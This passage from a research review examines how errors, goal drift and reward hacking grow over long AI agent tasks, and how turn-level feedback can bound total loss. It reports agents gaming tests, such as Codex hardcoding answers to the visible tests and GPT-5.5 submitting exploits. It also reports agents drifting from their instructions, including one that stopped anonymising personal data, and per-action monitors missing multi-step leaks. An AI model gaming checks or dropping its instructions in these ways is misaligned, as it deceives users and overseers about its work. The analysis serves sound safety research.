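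The results depended heavily on the set-up. With a second provider, the same model produced only two digests in 73 runs, both wrong. The most important condition was that the software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it on every turn. Without that, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls, even when Pai and Xian copied the reasoning word for word into its visible messages. The Qwen3 models in the running-sum test did well without their earlier reasoning, but their training had prepared them for that.

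In the hardest version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model. The second copy answered each arithmetic question three times, and taking the majority answer removed most of its errors. The remaining failures came mainly from the first copy, which passed on a wrong number or skipped a step.

Several runs jumped straight from round 39 to round 48 and all of them failed, so the failures were not all random. Errors that recur at the same step violate the assumption of independent errors behind $p^H$. The study shows that a model can carry exact information through a long chain of steps, but it doesn't measure whether late calls are less reliable than early ones.

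### Do the steps get harder?

Newer models also score lower on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. But whole-task scores would fall with length even if every step were equally reliable.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records per run. For each record, it had to increase a counter, add two numbers and flag the record if it had appeared before. Over 20 runs, it never got the counter wrong, and its ordinary processing showed no clear decline. But its risk of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

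Much of this increase came from the steps getting harder. A record could repeat one from 150 or 300 steps earlier only late in a run, and the model missed many of those repeats. Of the repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. False alarms on new records rose from 1 to 39, perhaps because the model had more old records to confuse them with.

Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to the counter in the model's answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value. When each later message stated the correct count, the model instead returned to the right value within two steps in every run.

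### How often do agents notice and repair mistakes?

Real agents get more feedback than a model that only keeps a running total, because commands fail and tests report errors. Agents still show something like self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failed runs and estimated that 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on household tasks resembled it. These descriptions can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

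*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, on command-line tasks. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made and repaired at least one error. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. Once a run can no longer recover, no later error can be the decisive one, so the early median doesn't mean that later steps are safer.

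In one failed run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder on step 2. The command failed without a message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place before an error appeared on step 23. Error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded in time to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,403 errors by agents that use websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of them, or 52%, usually within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. One unrepaired error was often enough to fail the task. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, but only 18% when they repaired some and 21% when they repaired none.

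The numbers are much lower for errors that agents have already failed to repair. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) restarted six agents from points in their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the decisive mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. The agents recognised a problem in at most 44% of cases. GPT 5.5 fully recovered most often, but at its best it completed only 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Noticing the error helped surprisingly little. Runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent noticed it and 12.2% when it didn't.

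Hu and colleagues used only failed runs, so they left out every mistake that an agent repaired well enough to succeed. Their results and Duan and colleagues' 52% can therefore both be right. Neither study measures recoverability in the formal sense, because an expert might be able to undo an error that the agent can't.

Agents can learn to repair more of their mistakes. Hu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 8,577 examples, each containing an unnoticed mistake followed by a successful continuation. The model then noticed 35% of its own errors, up from 20%, compared with 24% after training on the same amount of text from successful runs. It also did better on tasks started from scratch, completing 24.5% instead of 9.2%. This supports the idea behind DAgger that a policy needs examples from the states its own mistakes lead to.

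Removing mistakes from the history is less reliable for agents than for a running sum, where the total exists only in the text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The models got 50% of the next few values right with the original history, but 44% when the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value. Accuracy rose to 66% when the mistake was left visible and a note gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content.

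All these tasks have a right answer, and agents usually discover a mistake because something contradicts it. A behaviour learned from a faulty reward, such as disabling failing tests, may cause no contradiction, so agents may not repair it at the rates above.

None of these experiments varied a learned reward. A direct test could have a reward model score the same reply after histories with more and more mistakes, and measure whether the scores become less accurate.

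## Do agents stray further from the intended goal on longer tasks?

An agent can carry out every step competently and still work towards something its developers didn't want. A faulty reward tends to cause this kind of failure, because it trains the policy to do the wrong thing well. On a long task, the direction of departures from the intended goal matters as much as their size, because departures in the same direction add up, while random ones partly cancel.

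### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents pass the tests they can see without building what the user asked for. Its 30 programming tasks range in size from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel, with about 110,000.

The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. It writes code, runs these tests and revises the code over many steps. Hidden tests then check combinations of the same features. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. With $s_{\text{vis}}$ and $s_{\text{hid}}$ for the two pass rates, the "reward hacking gap" is

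$$\Delta = s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{hid}} .$$

The reference solution passes every test in both sets, so a gap of zero is possible on every task.

The experiments covered about 2,000 runs by OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, using several models. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely, and the gap between the two was larger on larger projects. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives about 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, so it describes the worst runs, not typical ones. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines.

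The increase in the gap from 20 points to 47 would be a mild form of compounding if the gap measured departure from the user's goal and code size measured the horizon, but both assumptions are doubtful. If the loss on a project is its gap times its size, then loss that grew in proportion to size would leave the gap constant, and loss that grew with the square of size would give a project ten times as large ten times the gap. The increase from 20 to 47 is between these two cases.

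### Why large projects have large gaps

The number of visible tests hardly changes with project size. The last column of the table shows the average number of visible tests divided by the average project size.

| Size of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
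| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The code grows about ninefold from the first row to the last, so the visible tests cover a much smaller part of a large project. An honest agent that fixes every fault the tests reveal would still leave more faults in the larger program. Suppose a hidden test depends on connections between features that no visible test checks, and each connection works 90% of the time. The hidden test then passes 90% of the time with one connection and 53% with six. If an honest agent passes every visible test, the gap between its visible and hidden pass rates would grow from 10 points to 47.

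Zhao and colleagues partly tested this explanation by adding visible tests that combine features. The gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap on the C compiler task rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Thin coverage therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. A better check on the trend would keep the number of tests per line of code the same for small and large projects.

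Using the gap to measure hacking also counts programs that are merely unfinished. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common problem was that an agent had built each feature separately, so the features worked alone but failed together. They regard this as gaming the visible tests, but a programmer who ran out of time could produce the same kind of program. The agents may well have run out of time, since each step was limited to ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, regardless of the project's size. These fixed limits also make code size a poor substitute for the number of turns, because it measures how much work a task needs rather than how long the agent worked on it.

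The gap can also arise because the hidden tests check behavior that the visible tests don't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision, using tests other than SpecBench's. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects such programs, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would therefore have a gap of about 20 points. A compiler that didn't work at all would have no gap, because it would fail both sets of tests.

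Stronger models had smaller gaps, although all the models did about equally well on the visible tests. This fits the idea that the gap mostly reflects how well a model can build a large system. If it mostly reflected skill at finding exploits, we might expect stronger models to have larger gaps.

Still, one run contained a clear case of reward error. On the C compiler task, Codex produced a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure compared only visible scores, so it selected the program with stored answers. This could also happen on a short task, since it requires only two candidates and a score that ranks them in the wrong order.

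### Does a longer search make it worse?

In SpecBench, more steps didn't reliably close the gap, as they should have if agents began with crude programs and improved them later. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap often grew as the search went on.

The choice of search method had no consistent effect on the gap. Codex had its largest gap with a method that follows a single line of revisions and keeps the best version so far, while OpenCode had its largest with a method that explores several branches. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three methods that Zhao and colleagues tried.

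An earlier study by the same team, which the paper includes as an appendix, found a clearer trend with small programs for graphics processors. The agent saw how fast its program ran on its own, while the hidden measure was the speed of a whole training run that used the program. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure but none on the hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

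Part of that rise may be automatic, because a task can count as hacked only once the agent has achieved some visible gain, and more tasks reach that point with more steps. A program can also really be faster but make no measurable difference to a training run that spends little time on it. But we would expect this trend if the agent finds most of the real improvements in early steps and finds weaknesses in the score in later ones.

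Asking the agent to review its own work for signs of hacking had mixed results. On the graphics tasks, two of the four versions of this review lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two did not lower it. On a second benchmark made up of optimisation problems, one version raised the rate from 44% to 65%.

In these studies, more steps mean more attempts to raise the score on the same task, so the number of steps is closer to a measure of optimisation strength than of horizon. The score was also a fixed set of tests or a speed measurement, not a learned reward. The results support the earlier point that optimising an imperfect score harder can widen the gap between the score and the goal, but they don't show that each additional turn of an ordinary task widens it.

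### Attempts to cheat on very long tasks

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, looked for deliberate exploits in much longer runs. Each of their 20 tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language. The agents had 2 to 10 hours per run and processed an average of 27 million tokens. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software tried each task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, and no combination had a success rate above 30%.

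The researchers used a language-model judge to help search every run for attempts to exploit the tests or their environment. They found attempts in 13.8% of runs, and in 10.2% (132 runs) the agent submitted work containing the exploit. The benchmark's checks caught all 132, so none earned any reward. METR's reviewers, by contrast, found cheating in runs that automatic scoring had accepted.

The zero could be an undercount, since an exploit that neither the judge nor the checks recognised would be recorded as a legitimate success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. But if developers trained an agent with checks of this quality, the exploits that the checks caught would earn no reward, so training would not reinforce them.

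SWE-Marathon can't show whether cheating becomes more common as tasks get longer, because it has no short tasks for comparison. But length alone doesn't determine the rate, since on the same 20 tasks GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The software around the model also mattered. In a subset of failed runs that Desai and colleagues classified by cause, hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 24% with another.

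Many of the long runs went wrong in a way that served no goal, with agents repeating the same tool call up to 877 times in a row. Claude Code succeeded in 41.9% of the runs with the least repetition and 3.2% of those with the most. Repetition may be a result of being stuck rather than a cause of failure, but either way these agents weren't moving steadily towards a wrong goal.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

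Tests of finished software measure only an agent's final result. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, followed agents step by step to measure *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time.

In their simulation, a model manages an investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, might tell it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, the model receives market data and buys or sells shares. News articles and emails put pressure on it to pursue profit instead, without ordering it to change its goal. The drift score measures how much less of its available money the model invests in line with its goal than it does in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

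When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful prompt, which told the model to pursue only that goal, nearly eliminated the drift. So even large scores under a weak prompt may partly reflect uncertainty about what the user wanted.

In a harder version, the model was told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Models had more trouble returning when they had pursued profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never had a drift score above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 such steps, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old shares.

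Arike and colleagues also tested why longer first phases caused more drift. When they replaced the whole phase with an equally long string of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, not simply forgetting a distant instruction. This copying resembles the self-conditioning in the running-sum experiments. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

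The scoring rule makes it difficult to tell whether small departures accumulate in one direction. An agent that follows its goal more closely than in the comparison run gets a score of 0, not a negative score, so random variation alone produces a positive average. For example, if the differences between runs follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average drift score is 0.04. If behaviour becomes noisier in longer contexts, the average will rise even if the agent doesn't move systematically away from the goal. Noise can't explain scores near 0.9, but it could explain small increases.

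All the emails and articles push the agent the same way, so the experiment shows that agents give in to repeated pressure, but not that an agent left alone would wander steadily away from its goal.

### Newer models and inherited mistakes

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025 and a score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself. Under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

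The same models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, generally moved further from the goal. Models that reasoned before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. This is covariate shift again, since GPT-4o mini's mistakes put the other models in states they wouldn't normally reach. The takeover test used a single GPT-4o mini run, so some of the differences between models may be specific to that run.

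Some of the apparent drift came from old mistakes that agents left in place, not from a goal that kept shifting. In the longest test with a change of goal, most models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. If a fund starts with 100 units in the wrong shares and the agent puts 10 units into the right ones on each of ten steps, half of the fund is still wrong at the end. Its drift score is then 0.5, although all ten purchases were correct. In the takeover test under pressure, GPT-5 mini consistently corrected the portfolio once the prompt explicitly said to use all the available money, including existing holdings.

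Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through models' own runs by editing the system prompt after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal when it used extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, its own history of consistently pursuing the old goal usually kept it from switching.

### Which way do coding agents drift?

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) shows the direction of drift most clearly. Agents received 12 programming requests in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code argued for the opposite value. Each experiment had ten runs.

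When the instruction favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. It rarely broke the instruction when the two values were swapped. Across the three pairs of values in the study, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted mainly towards security and privacy.

These departures go in one direction, but that direction may not be away from what developers intend. One instruction told the agent to write passwords directly into the source code, and many developers would be glad if an agent stopped doing that. The departures probably happen because training gave the models a preference for secure code, which the comments then reinforced. Drift can also be harmful, as when Grok Code Fast 1 stopped anonymising personal data after comments argued that the full data were more useful.

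The growth over time could come from the agent's longer history or from the persuasive comments it had read, since both increased with each request. Without those comments, agents broke their instructions much less often, although violations rose in one comparison for two of the models. A language-model judge that looked for deliberate violations didn't confirm these, so they may have been mistakes in following the instruction.

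### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift in conversations settles at a stable level. They used GPT-4.1 as the standard for staying on task and, at each turn, measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of each of three open models, given the same history. Over conversations of up to about ten turns, the divergence fluctuated within a band and didn't keep growing. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the divergence in most cases.

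To estimate the stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes from turn to turn:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, divergence tends to move toward $-a/b$, whether it starts above or below it. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

But a negative slope is weak evidence for a stable level. Suppose the divergence rises by 0.5 on every turn forever, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 2. An unusually high measurement will probably be followed by a lower one because the noise is different next time. Over ten turns the fitted slope would be about −0.7, which the method would treat as evidence of a stable level that doesn't exist. The flat curves are better evidence, but ten turns are too few to rule out slow growth. The level is also hard to interpret,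 since a small model can differ from GPT-4.1 in wording while still pursuing the goal.

### Do long runs fail in the same way each time?

If an agent has learned to pursue the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way whenever it repeats a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by running models at least 30 times on each task and splitting the error into two parts:

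$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of its results around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For a coding task, the calculation uses the unit tests that the submitted code passes. If a model passes a test in a share $p$ of its runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is $p$. Models with the same average score can differ in incoherence. For example, a model that always passes one of two tests and always fails the other has an average score of 50% and an incoherence of 0, while a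 model that passes each test in half of its runs has the same average score but an incoherence of 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of reasoning and the number of actions. This held for science questions, AI safety questions and SWE-bench software tasks, with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Harder problems take longer, so they also split the runs on each problem into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs were more incoherent, although their average scores were similar.

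In a smaller experiment, Hägele and colleagues used behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning, to train small networks to copy the steps of an optimisation program. When the networks then continued from their own outputs, the share of error due to variance rose as the runs went on. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. So copying errors can grow over a sequence without all pushing the result in the same direction.

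It is less clear that length causes the inconsistency. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all but Claude Sonnet 4. A run may instead be long because the model is uncertain and keeps revising its answer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a further explanation, that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. This objection is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for software tasks, where the agent doesn't choose from a fixed list.

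Other critics question what the measure means. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, points out that it gives only the share of error due to variance, not the amount of bias or variance. If a model's total error falls from 10% to 1% while its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, its squared bias falls from 5% to 0.1% and its variance falls from 5% to 0.9%. The model has become more reliable in both respects, so "incoherent" is a misleading name for the change. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. RobertM objected mainly to the hot mess paper's conclusions about future AI systems, and thought it could honestly have reported the result on task length.

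In reply, one of the study's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The author distinguished this from correlation between errors within a single run, which the study did not measure. How error grows with horizon depends on the correlation within a run.

For example, one agent might pick a random wrong direction at the start of each run and keep to it, while another picks a new one every turn. Within a run, the first agent's departures add up, while the second's mostly cancel. Over many runs, both agents' average departure is zero, so both have an error-incoherence of 1. An agent that misreads a request early and sticks to its reading, as models did in Laban and Hayashi's conversations, behaves like the first agent, so its departures accumulate even though its failures look random across runs.

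The study also leaves out errors in the reward. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which have right answers or reliable tests. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect the second gap to dominate as models become more capable, because better training removes the other errors but not this one. A policy that has learned to exploit a faulty reward would fail the same way run after run, as the counselling model did.

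## When can feedback on each turn bound the whole trajectory?

Turn-level feedback can bound the total loss if each label measures how much the agent's action reduces long-run performance. Suppose an expert could take over a bug-fixing task at any point, and would succeed 95% of the time from the start. If the agent's first edit lowers the expert's success rate to 94%, the loss from that edit is one percentage point, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

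With $V^E(s)$ for the expert's expected total reward from state $s$, and $Q^E(s,a)$ as before for the total when the expert takes over after action $a$, the cost is

$$c(s,a) = V^E(s) - Q^E(s,a).$$

By the performance-difference lemma, the expected costs of the agent's own turns add up exactly to its loss relative to the expert. If the average cost per turn is $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi) = H\varepsilon .$$

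If the agent's actions lower the chance of success by an average of 0.1 percentage points per turn, then over 50 turns its success rate is 90% when the expert's is 95%. If these reductions are only estimated, with an average estimate of $\hat\varepsilon$ and an average error of $\xi$ on the agent's own turns, the total loss over $H$ turns is at most $H(\hat\varepsilon+\xi)$.

The equation holds even when one mistake leads to others, because $\varepsilon$ includes the loss from the later mistakes. Compounding would appear as a higher average loss $\varepsilon$ on longer tasks, so the total loss grows linearly with task length only if $\varepsilon$ stays constant.

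### What the labels must measure

The guarantee depends on four conditions, and each can fail in an ordinary task.

- The labelled states must be ones the agent reaches. Suppose the labels come from an older agent that always worked on a test copy of a database, and they show no loss. If the new agent opens the live database in 2% of runs and ruins the task each time, the labels miss the whole loss.
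- Each label must count later consequences. An agent that deletes old backups to free disk space fixes the immediate error, so a rater who judges only that turn will see no cost. The cost appears ten turns later, when an update fails and the agent has nothing to restore.
- The labels must stay accurate after training optimises against them. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that learned models that score steps can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking. If such a model accepts the excuse that a failing test is "unreliable", training can turn a rare excuse into the standard response to every failing test.
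- The harm must add up over turns. An agent that gets 49 of a contract's 50 clauses right has an average score of 98%, but the one wrong clause may make the contract useless.

Turns that look harmless individually can also cause harm together. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Each action is safe alone, but the sequence can leak the credentials. A monitor that judges each action separately can't detect this.

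Feedback on each turn can bound the whole trajectory when each label is based on the full history. Let $v_t$ be the probability, given everything up to turn $t$, that the run ends in a leak if a careful expert takes over. Reading the document leaves $v_t$ near zero, because the expert wouldn't send the credentials to anyone. Sending the email raises it to 1. The changes in $v_t$ add up to the final outcome, so in principle any harm to the whole run raises $v_t$ on some turn. Estimating $v_t$ becomes hard when harm builds up slowly, as with 50 database queries that each reveal one harmless detail and together identify a patient.

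The labels must also cover everything the developers care about. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which a coding agent completes an ordinary task but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data. If the labels measure only the chance of completing the task, the bound still holds but does not cover this harm.

### Scores that add up to the right total

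Labels that count consequences can still mislead if training adds up the wrong quantity. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two common choices. One is the Q-value $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the expected total reward if some policy $\mu$ continues after the action. The other is the advantage $Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$, which measures how much the action improves on what $\mu$ would have achieved. (The cost $c$ is the expert's advantage with its sign reversed.)

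Jia and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of advantages also maximises the true total reward. This holds for any $\mu$, even a poor one, because the two totals differ only by the constant $J(\mu)$. They also construct a problem in which maximising the sum of Q-values loses at least a third of the largest possible reward.

Q-values fail when training adds them over turns, because the sum counts the same future reward again on every turn. Suppose one bug fix takes one turn and always works, while another takes ten turns and works 60% of the time. The Q-values add up to 1 for the quick fix and 6 for the slow one, so training would favour the slow one. If $\mu$ would succeed half the time from the start, the advantages add up to 0.5 for the quick fix and 0.1 for the slow one. Q-values are still fine for comparing two actions in the same state.

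*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the general condition. Training on step rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best final outcome only if the actions' cumulative values, rather than their individual scores, favour the same actions as the outcome does. One safe method is potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to each turn's reward. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a start and end term that is the same for every policy.

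### Harms that must not happen even once

For some harms, such as leaking a password, developers care about the chance of any violation during a run. If $p_t$ is the chance of a violation on turn $t$, the union bound gives

$$P(\text{any violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} p_t .$$

If the chance of a violation on each turn is at most 0.005%, or one in 20,000, the chance of any violation over 200 turns is at most 1%. This holds even if the turns aren't independent. If they are, a chance of 0.00503% per turn would give 1%, so the bound is nearly exact. It is looser when violations cluster. If every run with a violation has ten of them, a rate of 0.005% per turn means only 0.1% of runs contain any.

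Confirming such a low rate takes many labels. If reviewers check $n$ random turns and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, so they need 60,000 clean turns to establish a rate below 0.005%. Finding no violations in 300 complete runs would support the same 1% limit directly. Those runs also contain 60,000 turns, so labelling separate turns saves no work here.

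An automatic judge would need to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe turns, it would raise about 60 false alarms in 60,000 turns, while the target rate allows only three real violations.

### Why a linear bound can be too weak

A loss that grows only linearly with the number of turns can still equal the full value of the task. Suppose success has a reward of 1 and failure has a reward of 0. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 percentage points over 200 turns, the estimated loss and the label error must together average at most 0.025 points per turn. If the labels could understate the loss by 0.5 points per turn, the bound would allow a total loss of 100 points.

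Few raters could judge a turn that precisely. Developers could instead have the expert finish the task, as AggreVaTe does, to estimate how much an action lowers the chance of success. If that chance is near 50%, estimating one action's effect with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 5,000 completions each from the states before and after the action. Estimating the average effect over many turns takes fewer completions per turn.

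The bound is weaker still when the labels come from states that other policies visited. If the estimated advantages have a root-mean-square error of $\xi$ on the labelled data, Jia and colleagues bound the loss by $2H\sqrt{C}\,\xi$, plus any loss from imperfect optimisation. Here $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy could reach a state and action more often than they appear in the labelled data. With $H=50$, $C=4$ and $\xi=0.001$, the bound is 20 percentage points.

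By contrast, 1,000 complete runs with a reliable final check give the success rate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, whatever the horizon. Turn-level labels are therefore useful for measuring a finished agent mainly when no reliable final check exists, or when developers need to know which turns to improve.

### One label for a whole run

Labelling every turn takes a lot of work, so it matters whether an agent could learn as much from a single label at the end. Jia and colleagues compare turn-level labels (*process supervision*) with a single final label (*outcome supervision*) when the learner has only a fixed set of runs from an old policy. Each final label is a number between 0 and 1, the sum of turn rewards that the learner never sees. The learner chooses the reward function $\hat r$ whose turn rewards add up most closely to the observed totals.

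Learned turn rewards can be wrong even when their sums fit the totals well. The learned reward could be 0.3 too high on turn 4 and 0.3 too low on turn 9, so that the errors cancel in every old run. A new policy might repeat the action on turn 4 but avoid the one on turn 9, and the errors might no longer cancel.

The usual way to limit this danger is to require coverage of complete trajectories, but that can be impractical. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random on each of 20 turns, and the new policy always picks the first. The new policy's trajectory is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as it was under the old policy. But if the state at each turn doesn't depend on earlier choices, the new policy takes each action in each state at most twice as often as the old one did.

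Jia and colleagues prove that this much smaller ratio is enough. Let $f(\tau)$ be the learned reward's total error on trajectory $\tau$, and let $C_{sa}$ be the largest ratio, over all turns, states and actions, between how often the new and old policies reach that state and take that action. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; H^3\,C_{sa}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big],$$

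where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

The proof begins with a state that many of the old policy's runs pass through. The state contains everything that affects what follows, so the later part of a run doesn't depend on how the run got there. If the accumulated error on arrival were +0.2 in half of these runs and −0.2 in the other half, the later errors could not cancel both, because they can't depend on which half a run belongs to. Many runs would then have a large total error, contradicting the good fit. So for most states the old policy visits, the error on arrival must be close to a fixed number $g(s)$, and the error still to come must be close to $-g(s)$.

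The error on a turn from $s$ to $s'$ is therefore close to $g(s')-g(s)$. These differences cancel over a trajectory, even if the old policy never visited its states in that combination. The new policy may reach states where this argument fails, but on any turn it does so at most $C_{sa}$ times as often as the old policy. Adding up that risk over the turns gives one factor of $H$. The small deviations from $g(s')-g(s)$ also add up over the turns, which gives $H^2$ after squaring.

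The learned reward can therefore credit the wrong turns and still give nearly the right total for each policy. Its remaining errors have the same form as potential-based shaping.

With $n$ runs and $|\mathcal R|$ candidate reward functions, the error in a policy's estimated total reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

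If $C_{sa}$ stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of runs needed by eight. In the example with random choices, going from 20 turns to 40 would multiply the ratio for complete trajectories by a million. Developers can fit the reward on half of the runs, fill in the estimated turn rewards on the other half, and then train a policy on that second half with any method that expects turn rewards.

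The result extends to comparisons between two complete runs, but the bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of total rewards. For totals between 0 and $V$, the factor includes $e^{2V}$, which is about 7 when $V=1$ and 22,000 when $V=5$. When one run is far better than another, raters almost always choose it, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from their choices.

### Are turn-level labels necessary?

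Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the reason is probably the training algorithms and not a lack of information in the final labels. Their proof is a strong argument against the view that long tasks need turn-level labels because outcome labels would require exponentially more data, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of label are equally useful at realistic scales. For 50 turns, $C_{sa}=2$ and a million candidate reward functions, the constants in their proof imply that about 57 trillion runs are needed to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 99% confidence. A tighter proof could reduce that number a lot, but a bound that is polynomial in $H$ can still be too large to be practical.

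The assumption about states is a bigger problem for language models. Their state is the whole history, so the last state contains the complete trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{sa}$ then becomes essentially the ratio for complete trajectories, which can grow exponentially. Labelling every turn of the old runs wouldn't remove this problem, because turn-level labels also need to cover the states that the new policy reaches, so the two kinds of supervision may be equivalent here only because both can fail.

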